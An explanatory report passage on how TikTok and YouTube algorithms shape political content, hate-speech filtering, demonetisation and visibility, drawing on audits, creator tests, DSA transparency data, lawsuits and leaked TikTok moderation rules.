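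Ibrahim and colleagues also surveyed 1,008 American users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that their feeds had moved towards their own party. This fits the audit, but the sample was not representative, and respondents were recalling a year in which the Republicans had won.

A second audit of the same election, *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok* (Ge, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), studied how much news and politics TikTok showed to accounts with different interests. It used about 200 sock puppets and collected more than 217,000 distinct videos. Comparing the two data sets could show whether the partisan gap also appears when sock puppets are trained on other videos.

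### Records that would separate the explanations

TikTok could distinguish the four Romanian explanations much better than any outsider. It can count how many impressions came from the For You feed, searches, followed accounts and shared links. It can look for connections between accounts, such as shared devices or log-in patterns. It should also have a log of manual interventions, including changed labels and any "heating" of Georgescu's videos.

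| Explanation | What the records would probably show |
|---|---|
| Coordinated accounts | Linked accounts supplied much of the early engagement, before the feed began to spread the videos |
| Undisclosed payments | Views were concentrated in the videos of paid creators |
| Organic popularity | Unconnected people searched for Georgescu, followed him or shared his videos before recommendations rose |
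| Amplification by the recommender | The feed showed his videos more often than other videos with similar engagement from real users |

Researchers would need these figures by the hour or day from early November, because the timing matters as much as the totals. They would also need evidence from outside TikTok, since payments to influencers may have gone through banks and agencies, and the messages to volunteers are on Telegram. The retention order should have preserved at least some of TikTok's records for the Commission, but outside researchers do not have them, and one request for TikTok's data on the election was rejected.

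To explain the American gap, researchers would find it most useful to know how long real Democrats and Republicans watched videos attacking their own party. If both groups skipped these videos equally often and TikTok still showed more of them to Democrats, differences in viewing habits could not explain the gap. Researchers would then need to compare how many such videos were available to each group, and check TikTok's ranking rules and its log of manual interventions for differences in how the parties were treated.

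## Automated hate-speech filters on YouTube and TikTok

YouTube and TikTok ban hate speech, which broadly means attacks on people because of characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Both mainly use software to find it. Outsiders have found examples of permitted speech that the software blocked and hate speech that it missed, but they mostly have to rely on the companies' summaries to judge how often either error happens.

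### How the filters work

The simplest filters look for material the platform has already listed. A keyword filter blocks particular words or phrases. Hash matching does the same for images and videos by turning a file the platform has removed into a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, and comparing new uploads with it. Google says YouTube uses hashes to remove known videos of child sexual abuse automatically and has long used them against terrorist material. Matching works well for copies, but it can't recognise a new hateful video. It also ignores context, so a clip from a banned propaganda film could match whether an admirer or a history teacher uploaded it.

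Platforms use classifiers to check new material for hate speech. Google trains its classifiers on content that human reviewers have assessed and removed. One model can score the words in a title, comment or transcript, while others detect symbols in the picture or analyse the sound. Combining the scores helps because a sentence that is harmless on its own may be hateful next to a certain picture. But errors can also carry over between models, as when speech recognition gets a word wrong and the text classifier then scores the incorrect transcript.

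Platforms can also use a large language model, giving it the written rule and a comment and asking whether the comment breaks the rule. An older classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and usually needs new ones when the rules change. A language model costs more per comment, so a platform might use it only when a cheaper classifier is unsure. The overall error rates that YouTube and TikTok publish don't separate language models from older software.

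After YouTube's software flags a video, it may send the video to a human reviewer, remove it, restrict it to adults, penalise the channel or limit its advertising. YouTube and TikTok can also reduce a video's reach instead of removing it. Google says it needs human reviewers partly because algorithms can't always distinguish hate speech from provocative comedy.

YouTube channel owners make some moderation decisions themselves. They can block words of their choice and hold comments for review, according to Amadeu Antonio Stiftung's *Toolkit Automatisierte Moderation auf Social Media* (2025), a German guide to these tools. Anyone who wants to test YouTube's own filter therefore has to post comments on a channel whose settings they control.

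### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a filter checks 100,000 comments, of which 1,000 (1 per cent) are hateful. It catches 90 per cent of the hateful comments and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. False flags then outnumber correct ones by 4,950 to 900, because there are 99 times as many harmless comments as hateful ones. The filter's recall, the share of hateful comments it catches, is 90 per cent, but its precision, the share of flagged comments that are hateful, is only about 15 per cent.

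If b is the share of comments that are hateful, r is the recall and f is the share of harmless comments that the filter wrongly flags, then

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f).

On a channel where 10 per cent of comments are hateful, the same filter would have a precision of 67 per cent. A company could therefore publish very different precision figures for one filter, depending on where it measured.

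Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The middle row of the table below repeats the earlier example, and the other two rows use invented figures for the same 100,000 comments.

| Threshold | Hateful comments caught | Hateful comments missed | Harmless comments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 970 | 30 | 14,850 | 6% |
| Middle | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 15% |
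| High | 600 | 400 | 495 | 55% |

Using two thresholds, as TikTok does for videos, can reduce this trade-off. A platform could automatically remove the 1,095 comments above the high threshold and send reviewers the 4,755 between the middle and high thresholds, of which only 300 are hateful. If the reviewers made no mistakes, the platform would remove 900 hateful comments in total and 495 harmless ones, compared with 4,950 harmless ones if it automatically removed everything above the middle threshold.

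Human reviewers do a lot of the moderation. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), they clear millions of videos every quarter that the software flagged.

### When YouTube relied more on software

In spring 2020 the pandemic left YouTube with far fewer reviewers. YouTube let its software remove more videos without human review, rather than limit removals to what the remaining staff could check. It knew that this would take down some permitted videos. April to June was the first full quarter under this arrangement, so comparing it with the previous quarter gives a rough natural experiment.

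The removal figures below come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, the appeal counts from MyJoyOnline, and the success rates from YouTube. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
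| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 163,000 |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The first-quarter total is slightly uncertain because YouTube said removals had more than doubled, while The Jakarta Post (2020) called the new total "nearly double" the old one. Either way, reinstatements rose much faster than removals, which is good evidence that the software made more mistakes when fewer people reviewed its decisions.

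The 163,000 videos that YouTube reinstated on appeal are a minimum count of its mistaken removals. If the appealed videos were typical of the 11.4 million removed, about half of those removals would have been wrong. They were probably not typical, since people have more reason to appeal when they are sure they followed the rules. YouTube had also stopped giving channels strikes, or penalties, for most removals without human review, so some uploaders had less reason to appeal. YouTube could have measured the error rate by having reviewers check a random sample of the removed videos.

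During the experiment, YouTube had fewer people checking and also deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. The effects of these two changes are hard to separate, and the announcement included no separate figures for hate speech.

TikTok has moved towards automation more gradually. *TikTok continues to add users in EU* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that TikTok's moderation staff had shrunk significantly since 2024. In the second half of 2025, TikTok's software dealt with 93.8 per cent of violating content in the EU without prior human review, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.

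### Blocked words on TikTok

In 2022, staff who ran the TikTok account of Tagesschau, a German public news programme, noticed that some users couldn't see comments they had posted. Journalists from Tagesschau and the public broadcasters NDR and WDR then tried 100 words and phrases in comments from several accounts. Basic Thinking (2022) and Table.Media's *TikTok filters content in Germany* (2022) reported that 19 of them failed to appear in at least three attempts.

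The blocked words included "porn" and "sex", but also "gay", "queer", "LGBTQ" and "homosexual" (DW's *TikTok censoring LGBTQ, Nazi terms in Germany* (2022)). TikTok also blocked terms related to the Nazis and the name of the Chinese tennis player Peng Shuai. Users could still see their own blocked comments, so they had no reason to suspect anything unless they checked from another account.

The journalists repeated each word from different accounts, so chance or a single restricted account is unlikely to explain the result. But they chose which words to try, so the 19 words don't show how many German words TikTok blocked. They also couldn't tell why a word was blocked. TikTok might have blocked "gay" because people use it as an insult, which would also silence gay people describing themselves.

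Lüthje reports in *TikTok uses word filters in Germany to suppress certain comments* that a TikTok spokeswoman confirmed the company automatically filtered potentially harmful comments. TikTok unblocked some of the words after the journalists contacted it, much as Google changed its health results after Edelman's test.

A year earlier, the American creator Ziggi Tyler had found a filter that was easier to test because he could see at once when it rejected something. When he edited his profile on TikTok's Creator Marketplace, which connects creators with advertisers, the filter rejected "Black", "Black Lives Matter", "Black success" and "I am a Black man" but accepted "pro-white" and "supporting white supremacy" (Smith (2021), in *TikTok’s algorithm misreads creator’s pro-Black profile as a threat*). In a later video, Tyler showed that it accepted "Asian lives matter", "Latino lives matter"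 and "Arab lives matter" (TheGrio (2021), in *TikTok algorithm stops user from posting about BLM in viral video*). Changing one word at a time, as researchers did with the CVs, showed that the word "Black" made the difference.

TikTok apologised and said it had fixed the error, explaining that its hate-speech protections had flagged phrases "without respect to word order", according to the Daily Dot. Such a filter can't distinguish "Black people attack" from "attack on Black people". But ignoring word order doesn't explain why it rejected "Black" on its own, unless the software was combining the word with others in the profile. Tyler's test could not show how the filter worked internally, or whether TikTok used the same one for videos and comments.

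### Bias in research models and commercial tools

Researchers have studied this kind of error more systematically in research classifiers and commercial tools, which they can run themselves, unlike the filters that YouTube and TikTok use.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined collections of tweets that people had labelled to train classifiers. The labellers tended to mark tweets in African American English as offensive, and the classifiers learned to do the same, becoming up to twice as likely to label these tweets offensive as other tweets. Labellers marked fewer tweets as offensive when they were told which dialect a tweet was probably in. A classifier can therefore agree closely with its human labels and still be biased, because the labels themselves are biased.

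*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) contains 29 sets of test cases, many of them designed to check whether a filter can tell hate speech from harmless sentences that resemble it, such as replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. The two research models and two commercial tools tested often flagged these replies as hate speech. If a platform's filter made the same mistake, it would penalise people for arguing against hate.

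*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems, including the language models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an older Google tool, Perspective, on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people. Different systems often gave the same sentence very different scores, and they disagreed more about some groups than others. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested and may do better. But a platform that switches to a language model still has to choose a model and set the score at which comments are removed, and either choice could change whose comments it removes.

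### Error rates in the official reports

Article 15 of the DSA requires online services to report on the accuracy of their automated moderation, including its error rate. Article 42 requires very large platforms to break these figures down by official EU language. The breakdown matters for hate speech because a classifier trained mostly on English may do badly in Maltese.

In its report for the first half of 2025, Google estimated how many views went to YouTube videos that broke the rules, but did not give an error rate for YouTube's filters. For Google Maps, it did include accuracy by language, based on human checks of a random sample. Accuracy ranged from 72 per cent in Maltese to 94 per cent in Norwegian and Greek. Google can therefore do this kind of testing, though judging a hateful video may be harder than judging a restaurant review.

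The Commission introduced a standard template for transparency reports in July 2025, and platforms published the first reports using it in February 2026. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the results for the second half of 2025. YouTube and TikTok both reported by country instead of by language. Their overall figures, which cover all kinds of violation and exclude YouTube's advertisements, were as follows:

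| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |

Accuracy here is the share of all decisions that were right. YouTube's accuracy is very high, but its recall, the share of violations the software caught, is only 15 in every 10,000. If all three figures describe the same set of items, about 1.1 per cent of them broke the rules. A filter that flagged nothing would have been right about the other 98.9 per cent, so its accuracy would have been almost the same as YouTube's.

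YouTube's low recall is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that software first detects the vast majority of the content it acts on. In the first half of 2025, automated detection accounted for almost 99 per cent of YouTube's actions for which Google gave a detection method. Both could be true if YouTube calculated recall by counting only videos that the software removed without human help. Trujillo and colleagues do not explain the low recall, and it is not safe to conclude from it that YouTube misses nearly all hate speech.

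TikTok's figures have the opposite problem. All three could describe the same 1,000 items only if about 964 of those items broke the rules. The software would correctly flag 904 of them, miss 60, and wrongly flag 22 of the 36 permitted items. Such a sample would be very unlike ordinary video uploads, of which TikTok removed about 0.5 per cent worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, according to TechArena (2026).

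The recall of 93.8 per cent also equals the share of violating content that TikTok's software handled without prior human review. This suggests that TikTok calculated recall by dividing what its software caught by everything the company caught. If so, a hateful comment that neither the software nor a moderator found would not count as missed. The figure would measure how much of TikTok's moderation is automatic, but not how much hate speech gets through.

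TikTok's precision is easier to interpret, though it depends on how the company checked that decisions were correct. TikTok reported 112 million removals in the EU for that half-year. If software made 93.8 per cent of them and 2.4 per cent of those were wrong, it wrongly removed about 2.5 million items.

### What the Transparency Database can check

Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes or restricts content must send the user a statement of reasons that includes the rule it applied and whether it used automation. Online platforms also send these statements to the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission has run since September 2023. Anyone can search and download them, according to the Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Trujillo and colleagues collected 630 million statements from eight social media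 platforms for the second half of 2025.

The statements don't include or identify the post, so a researcher can count how many times TikTok removed something as harmful speech and how often software made the decision, but can't read the posts to check whether the decisions were right. Trujillo and colleagues also list earlier studies that found platforms often chose vague categories and cited their terms of service without naming the exact provision.

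Even the counts are unreliable. The database and the platforms' reports should give about the same total for actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules. YouTube reported 29.95 million such actions on users' content, but the database contained only 0.17 million. TikTok reported 258.69 million, compared with 169.18 million in the database. TikTok also submitted nothing on 36 days of the half-year, and its median delay was 17.6 days. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that platforms use partly separate processes to prepare the two sets of data.

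The database is also a poor guide to illegal hate speech. In the first half of 2025, platforms based 99 per cent of their moderation decisions on their own terms, according to the European Commission. TikTok says it bases all its own-initiative actions on its terms, so if it removes a post that is a crime in Germany, it will usually cite only its own rule in the statement.

### What removal counts leave out

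Google reported 3,673,287 actions against "Hateful / Abusive" content on YouTube in the EU in the first half of 2025. That number could rise because people posted more hate speech, or because YouTube lowered a threshold or widened its rules. In the base-rate example, a platform that removed everything above the middle threshold would report 5,850 removals, although only 1,000 comments were hateful and 100 of those would still be online.

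Changes in how platforms count removals can affect the reported totals more than changes in moderation do. TikTok reported about 27.8 million removals in the EU for the first half of 2025 (TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025)) and 112 million for the second, when it included comments for the first time. YouTube removed 9.7 million videos and posts in the first half of 2025 by closing channels, and Google did not sort these by type of violation. Google has also corrected old figures. Its *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that the original total of 228 million for early 2019 omitted some comment removals.

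YouTube's violative view rate is a better measure than removal counts because it includes violations that the filters missed. YouTube takes a random sample of views, has reviewers check the videos and calculates what share of the views went to videos that broke its rules. The rate was 0.10 to 0.12 per cent worldwide in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.14 to 0.15 per cent in the second.

But the rate covers every kind of violation except spam. If hate speech accounted for a tenth of the violating views, a sample of 10,000 views would include only one or two of hateful videos, so researchers would need a very large sample to follow changes over time. The rate also gives little weight to a hateful video that only a few hundred people watched, even if they were the people it attacked. It doesn't cover comments on videos.

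Disputes provide some outside evidence of hate speech that platforms miss. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that settles disputes under the DSA. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it overturned 70 per cent of the decisions it reviewed in which four platforms had refused to remove reported hate speech (83 per cent for TikTok and 58 per cent for YouTube), according to *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. Including other disputes, such as those over content that platforms had removed, it found the platforms wrong in more than 1,700 cases (Glismann (2026), in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*).

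These cases show that clear violations stay online even after someone reports them. They can't be used to estimate how common such violations are, because somebody had to see each post, report it and then challenge the platform's refusal to remove it. The percentages also don't separate the software's mistakes from those of human moderators.

Any measure of missed hate speech also depends on what the platform forbids, and YouTube has changed its rules without announcing it. In mid-December 2024, it gave moderators new training material on videos it considered in the public interest, such as council meetings and campaign rallies. Moderators could now leave such a video online if up to half of it broke the rules, up from a quarter. The *New York Times* revealed the change in June 2025, in a report The Star reprinted as *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025).

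A one-hour council meeting with 20 minutes of hateful speeches would have exceeded the old limit but could stay up under the new one. If YouTube's reviewers applied the new limit when they checked the sample of views, the violative view rate would fall even though people were watching the same videos. An outsider who saw fewer removals in early 2025 could easily have blamed the filters. In December 2025, about a year after moderators began using the looser limit, YouTube added more detail about public-interest exceptions to its published rules, including the hate speech policy (Naidu, 2025, *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*).

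## Advertisers, growth and visibility: YouTube's demonetisation and TikTok's leaked moderation rules

A video that passes YouTube's hate speech filters may stay online, but YouTube applies stricter rules to decide whether it can earn advertising money. The company publishes these rules but not how its software applies them. Creators and researchers have tested whether the software treats some groups unfairly, and whether videos that lose advertising also lose viewers. TikTok once had moderators limit the audience of disabled, poor or "ugly" users, under internal rules that became public only through leaks.

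### Who pays for the videos

YouTube shares part of its advertising revenue with creators in its Partner Program. Kingsley, Sinha and colleagues, in *Give everybody [..] a little bit more equity*, cite reports that YouTube made $15.1 billion from advertising in 2019 and paid creators more than $30 billion over three years. By August 2021, more than 2 million creators were eligible for a share, but the money was reportedly spread very unevenly.

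A company whose advertisement appears beside a racist video may seem to support the video, and some of its money may go to the person who made it. Advertisers also avoid harmless material. An airline, for instance, might not want to advertise before a careful documentary about a plane crash. The industry calls avoiding such embarrassment "brand safety".

In 2017 advertisers boycotted YouTube over hate videos. YouTube responded to this and other criticism by promising reforms, including removing hateful content, and most of the advertisers returned, according to The Markup's *Google Has a Secret Blocklist that Hides YouTube Hate Videos from Advertisers* (2021). By then YouTube was earning nearly $20 billion a year from advertising. Google therefore has a strong commercial reason to catch any video that might embarrass a brand. It has less reason to avoid wrongly flagging small creators, because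 their lost income costs the company little.

### From upload to appeal

YouTube's advertiser-friendly guidelines cover topics such as swearing, violence, sex and drugs. In *Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain*, Dunna, Keith and colleagues (2022) describe how YouTube applied them in 2020. A creator could upload a video as "unlisted", which hid it from the public while the software checked it. If the monetisation icon turned yellow, meaning limited or no ads, the creator could edit the video or appeal before publishing it. Creators with a good record could rate their own videos and start earning immediately, but YouTube could withdraw this privilege if it later found violations.

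When a creator appeals, a specialist reviews the video, title, thumbnail, description and tags as a whole, according to YouTube's *How advertiser-friendly monetization reviews work*. In 2020 this could take from a few hours to several weeks, and YouTube gave priority to videos with a lot of traffic. Delays cost creators money because videos tend to get most of their views in the first day or two. If a video gets 60,000 of its 100,000 views in its first two days and the creator wins an appeal on the third, 60 per cent of its views will have earned little or no advertising income.

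YouTube also stops whole channels from earning money when their videos feel interchangeable, even if each video would suit advertisers.

### What the guidelines allow

YouTube has relaxed several of its advertising rules in recent years. In November 2022 it announced that a video could lose all its advertising revenue for swearing in the first seven seconds. In March 2023 it reduced this to a partial loss, and since July 2025 a video can earn full revenue even with strong swearing at the start. YouTube lists these changes in its *Upcoming and recent ad guideline updates*, a log that runs from 2019 to March 2026.

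YouTube has also relaxed its rules on controversial issues. In September 2023 it began to allow full revenue for non-graphic discussion of abortion and adult sexual abuse. It acknowledged that some groups of creators felt they got more yellow icons because they covered subjects that disproportionately affected them. In January 2026 it extended full revenue to non-graphic videos that dramatise or focus on controversial issues. Jamaica Gleaner's *YouTube relaxes monetisation policy on videos with controversial content* (2026) lists domestic abuse, self-harm, suicide and sexual harassment among these issues. Videos that focus on child abuse or eating disorders still can't earn full revenue.

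Some rules are very precise. Until February 2026, a video that showed a gun magazine holding 29 rounds could earn full revenue, but one that showed a magazine holding 30 could not. YouTube's log of rule changes does not record when the company retrains its classifiers or changes a threshold, so a creator whose videos are suddenly marked yellow cannot check whether the software has changed.

### A test with 15,296 titles

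In 2019 three YouTube creators, known as Nerd City, InternetIsReal and Sealow, tried to find out which words made the software withhold advertising. Over four months they uploaded unlisted videos about two seconds long, each titled with a different term and with nothing in the picture or sound that might affect the decision. Tubefilter's *Nerd City Calls On YouTube For More Demonetization Transparency* (2019) reports that they tested 15,296 terms.

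Many of the results looked arbitrary. YouTube always demonetised "abortion" but never "abortions". It also demonetised "bold" and "Colorado" but allowed advertising on some homophobic slurs. It consistently demonetised "gay" but usually allowed "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" and "queer", though results for three of those four varied.

The creators then tried longer, invented titles. "Top 10 Lesbian Couples in Hollywood Who Got Married" was among those that lost advertising, according to The Independent. When they replaced "gay" with "happy" or "lesbian" with "friend" in the titles of demonetised videos, the videos always regained advertising.

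This is the same approach as changing only the name on a CV, and it is good evidence that these words affected the decision. But the creators should also have uploaded the demonetised titles again unchanged, to see how many would have regained advertising anyway. They should have tried "straight" in place of "gay" too, since "happy" removes the subject of sexuality. Because the videos were blank, the software had little to analyse except the title. It may give the same word much less weight when it can also analyse ten minutes of speech and pictures.

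YouTube replied that it had no list of LGBTQ-related words that triggered demonetisation. That can be true even if the creators were right, because a classifier can learn to associate a word with unsuitable videos without anyone listing it. Sealow favoured this explanation. Human reviewers had confirmed the demonetisation of some LGBTQ creators' videos for discussing sex, and of some anti-LGBTQ videos for being hateful. Training on both groups of videos would lead the software to associate the word "gay" with unsuitable content.

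Suppose reviewers had judged 30 per cent of past videos with "gay" in the title unsuitable, compared with 5 per cent of other videos. A classifier that used only the title might give every video with that word a 30 per cent probability of being unsuitable. If YouTube set the threshold at 20 per cent, it would demonetise all of them, including the 70 per cent that followed the rules. Classifiers for hate speech can pick up a similar bias from their labels.

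YouTube also said that it tested every new monetisation classifier on samples of videos by LGBTQ creators and found no bias, but it did not give Tubefilter the results. The most useful comparison would be between how often the software wrongly flagged suitable videos by LGBTQ creators and how often it did so for everyone else. Kingsley and colleagues later studied the three creators' materials and described their method, but did not repeat the creators' test or verify its results.

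### Tracking real videos

Dunna and colleagues instead studied real videos, monitoring 354,884 new ones from 9,695 channels in the Partner Program between 22 July and 9 September 2020. They found the channels through YouTube's "Trending" page and links on 326 Reddit forums, which they chose to include plenty of political and controversial material. Software loaded each video's page at least once every two hours and checked for the code that makes an advertisement play. It loaded the page five times at each check to avoid mistaking a chance absence of advertisements for demonetisation.

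Only 0.48 per cent of the videos lost advertising during the study. That figure excludes decisions YouTube made before a video became public. Creators complain most about these decisions, which they see as a yellow icon straight after uploading. Another 11 per cent of the videos never carried advertising in that period. The researchers couldn't tell how many of these YouTube had demonetised, because some creators choose not to run advertisements.

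Of the 1,726 videos in the 0.48 per cent, 484 later got their advertising back, which Dunna and colleagues treat as a sign of many false positives. A video's chance of getting its advertising back depended strongly on the size of its channel.

| Channel's subscribers | Videos that lost advertising | Share of those that regained it | Median time to final status for those that regained it |
|---|---|---|---|
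| 1,000 to 100,000 | 0.47% | 19.9% | 228 hours |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 0.49% | 30.2% | 133 hours |
| Over 1 million | 0.33% | 41.2% | 113 hours |

About 376 of every 100,000 videos from the smallest channels lost advertising and did not regain it during the study, compared with 194 from the largest. YouTube's policy of reviewing high-traffic videos first could explain the difference in speed. Large channels may also appeal more often or know the rules better, so the table does not prove that YouTube judged the same video differently depending on who uploaded it.

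The researchers found no sign that one word in a title was enough to make a video lose its advertising. The word with the highest rate was "spiderman", and 30.3 per cent of videos with it in the title lost advertising. Videos about Black Lives Matter or LGBTQ subjects did not lose advertising unusually often. But the LGBTQ group had only 740 videos, and its rate of 0.512 per cent means about four lost advertising, too few to rule out a substantial bias. The result is also compatible with the 2019 test, because that test recorded YouTube's first decision on unlisted videos and this study recorded later changes to public ones.

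A cluster of videos about Islam had a demonetisation rate of 4.23 per cent, more than eight times the average, and only 1.9 per cent of the affected videos regained advertising. The researchers watched examples and could not explain why. They attributed an even higher rate among basketball videos to probable copyright claims, because those videos mostly contained clips from professional games.

YouTube was also using fewer human reviewers than usual because of the pandemic, so the error rates may not be typical. Nobody can repeat the study in the same way, because in November 2020 YouTube began showing advertisements on videos whose creators received no share of the money. An advertisement on a video therefore no longer shows that its creator is being paid.

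### Keywords that advertisers could not use

Advertisers can also choose which videos their ads appear on. Google's ad-buying system, Google Ads, suggests YouTube videos and channels when an advertiser enters a keyword. The Markup, an American news site that investigates technology, tested which keywords Google blocked.

For *How We Discovered Google's Hate Blocklist for Ad Placements on YouTube* (2021), The Markup used 86 terms associated with hate, and 62 social and racial justice terms drawn from the suggestions of four advocacy groups. At first Google blocked only 28 of the hate terms. Advertisers could get round almost all of those blocks by removing a space or adding an "s". For example, Google blocked "White genocide" but suggested 440 videos for "Whitegenocide".

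The comparison with the other list was embarrassing for Google, which blocked "Black Lives Matter" and "Black power" but offered advertisers more than 100 million videos and channels for "White power". It also blocked "Muslim fashion" but not "Christian fashion" (The Markup, *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos*, 2021). Google then changed both lists.

| | 86 hate terms | 62 social justice terms |
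|---|---|---|
| Blocked at first | 28 | About a third |
| Blocked after The Markup contacted Google | 83 | More than 80% |

Google said the failure to block hate terms was a mistake. It declined to answer questions about the social justice terms, but did not dispute the findings. Its advertising policy says it prevents targeting by "identity and belief" partly because advertisers could use such categories to stigmatise people. That could justify blocking "Muslim fashion", but only if Google treated other religions the same way. It began to do so after The Markup shared its findings with outside experts.

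A blocked keyword does not mean that YouTube has demonetised videos on that subject. An advertiser who can't search for "Black Lives Matter" may still advertise on a video about it by choosing a broader audience. Videos that Google suggests for an allowed keyword may also be demonetised already. The Markup bought a campaign on far-right videos that Google had suggested for "Whitegenocide". Google Ads listed the campaign as "eligible", but no advertisement ran in three days. A Google spokesman later said that YouTube had already barred those videos from earning money. The keyword test therefore showed what Google offered advertisers, but not which creators lost income or how much.

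The Markup could identify blocked terms because Google's system responded differently to them than to strings of random letters. Google made the two responses identical for terms it blocked later, so an outsider who gets no results for a term can no longer tell whether Google has blocked it or has no matching videos.

### What the courts did not decide

Eight LGBTQ creators sued YouTube in August 2019, alleging that it discriminated against their videos by removing, restricting or demonetising them. A court dismissed the case in 2021 and again after the creators amended it (Goldman, 2022, *Court Again Rejects Lawsuit Over YouTube’s Allegedly Discriminatory Content Moderation*). In July 2023 the court dismissed the case with prejudice, so the creators could not amend and refile it.

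By then the case depended on what YouTube had promised its users. YouTube said in its published rules that it applied them to everyone equally, whatever the creator's background. But the law professor Eric Goldman explains in *Court Finally Rejects “Discrimination” Lawsuit Against YouTube* that the company had apparently added that sentence in 2021, two years after the creators sued. YouTube's earlier treatment of the creators therefore could not have broken that promise.

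Black and Hispanic creators brought a similar case, *Newman v. Google LLC*, in June 2020. In August 2023 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the sentence about equal treatment could be an enforceable promise and that racial bias in the algorithm was "certainly plausible". But it dismissed the case with prejudice because the creators had not described enough evidence that the algorithm had discriminated against them.

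The plaintiffs had compared 32 of their restricted videos with 58 unrestricted ones that they attributed to white users. Of the 58, 26 came from large corporations, which the complaint counted as white. One comparison paired a video about the casting of a Black actress as the Little Mermaid with a video of a man playing a holiday-themed video game. A few pairs were more similar. The judge saw no obvious difference between one creator's boxing videos and the unrestricted videos they were compared with, but he had no information on how YouTube treated other videos by the same people, so he could not tell discrimination from ordinary error.

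The complaint was mostly about Restricted Mode, a setting that hides some videos from users such as schoolchildren, and gave few details about demonetisation. Both cases ended over what the creators had alleged, before any trial of the evidence, so neither court decided whether YouTube's software was biased. The creators could have helped their case by finding better-matched videos, but only YouTube had the scores and decisions for a large sample of comparable videos.

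### Do demonetised videos lose recommendations?

Some creators and researchers suspect that YouTube recommends videos less once they lose advertising. YouTube would have a financial reason to, since it earns more when people watch videos with advertisements. Google's 2019 paper on ranking described a system that predicts engagement and satisfaction, not advertising income, but it did not cover every rule that affects recommendations.

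Dunna and colleagues looked for an effect in channels' total views. For each demonetised video, they calculated

R = new channel views in the 7 days after demonetisation / new channel views in the 7 days before.

If a channel gained 100,000 views in the week before demonetisation and 90,000 in the week after, R would be 0.9, a fall of 10 per cent. The researchers compared 226 demonetised videos from 109 channels with 77,166 videos from channels where they had seen no demonetisation. For the comparison videos, they measured the change around a date seven days after each video entered the study.

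| Channel's subscribers | Average change, demonetised | Average change, comparison | Difference (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −9.9% | +1.9% | −11.8 | −21.5 to −0.9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | +21.6% | +5.5% | +16.1 | −1.4 to +36.0 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | −29.9% | +0.2% | −30.1 | −43.7 to −12.1 |
| Over 1 million | +7.8% | +2.4% | +5.4 | −4.6 to +16.3 |

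Only the middle of the three size groups shows a statistically significant fall. The estimates for the smallest and largest channels are rises, which would be odd if YouTube automatically reduced recommendations for every demonetised video. The middle group's result also comes from just 44 channels. The researchers calculated the intervals as if each video were an independent case, although several videos from one channel share nearly the same view counts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

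A technical problem also prevented the researchers from recording views for each video, so a channel's total might have fallen because another video was losing popularity. They did not know whether viewers had come from recommendations, searches or links on other sites.

Even a clear fall in a demonetised video's recommendations could have another cause. A graphic or borderline video may lose advertising under one rule and recommendations under a separate one. Demonetisation may also come just before interest would have faded anyway. Basketball highlights attract copyright claims while the game is news, and people stop watching them a few days later whether or not they carry advertisements. Similarly, YouTube may recheck a controversial video because it has suddenly become popular, shortly before viewers lose interest.

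YouTube could separate these explanations by comparing videos just below and just above the risk score at which they lose advertising. If the threshold were 0.80, videos scoring 0.79 and 0.81 would be almost equally risky, but only the second group would lose advertising. A sharp drop in recommendations at the threshold would suggest that losing advertising itself reduces recommendations, as long as the recommender did not use the same cut-off. A gradual decline across all scores would suggest that the two systems were responding to the same content. Outsiders have neither the scores nor the number of times YouTube recommended each video, and the existing evidence is too weak to establish or rule out a penalty.

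### TikTok's rules on disability, looks and poverty

In *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities* (2019), Köver and Reuter used leaked documents to show that TikTok had told moderators to mark videos of disabled people and restrict how far they spread. Queer and fat users were also affected. The rules covered people whom TikTok considered especially vulnerable to cyberbullying because of their physical or mental condition. According to Business Insider, TikTok admitted using such a policy but called it "blunt and temporary" and said it was meant to reduce bullying.

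The bullying explanation fits the wording of those rules, though they reduced the audience of the likely victims instead of restricting the bullies. It fits a second leak less well. In March 2020 The Intercept's *TikTok Told Moderators to Suppress Posts by “Ugly” People and the Poor* described leaked instructions for moderators to suppress posts by users they considered too ugly, poor or disabled. The Intercept reported that the aim was to attract new users, so the motive was growth rather than protection. The leak also included instructions to punish livestreams that harmed "national honor".

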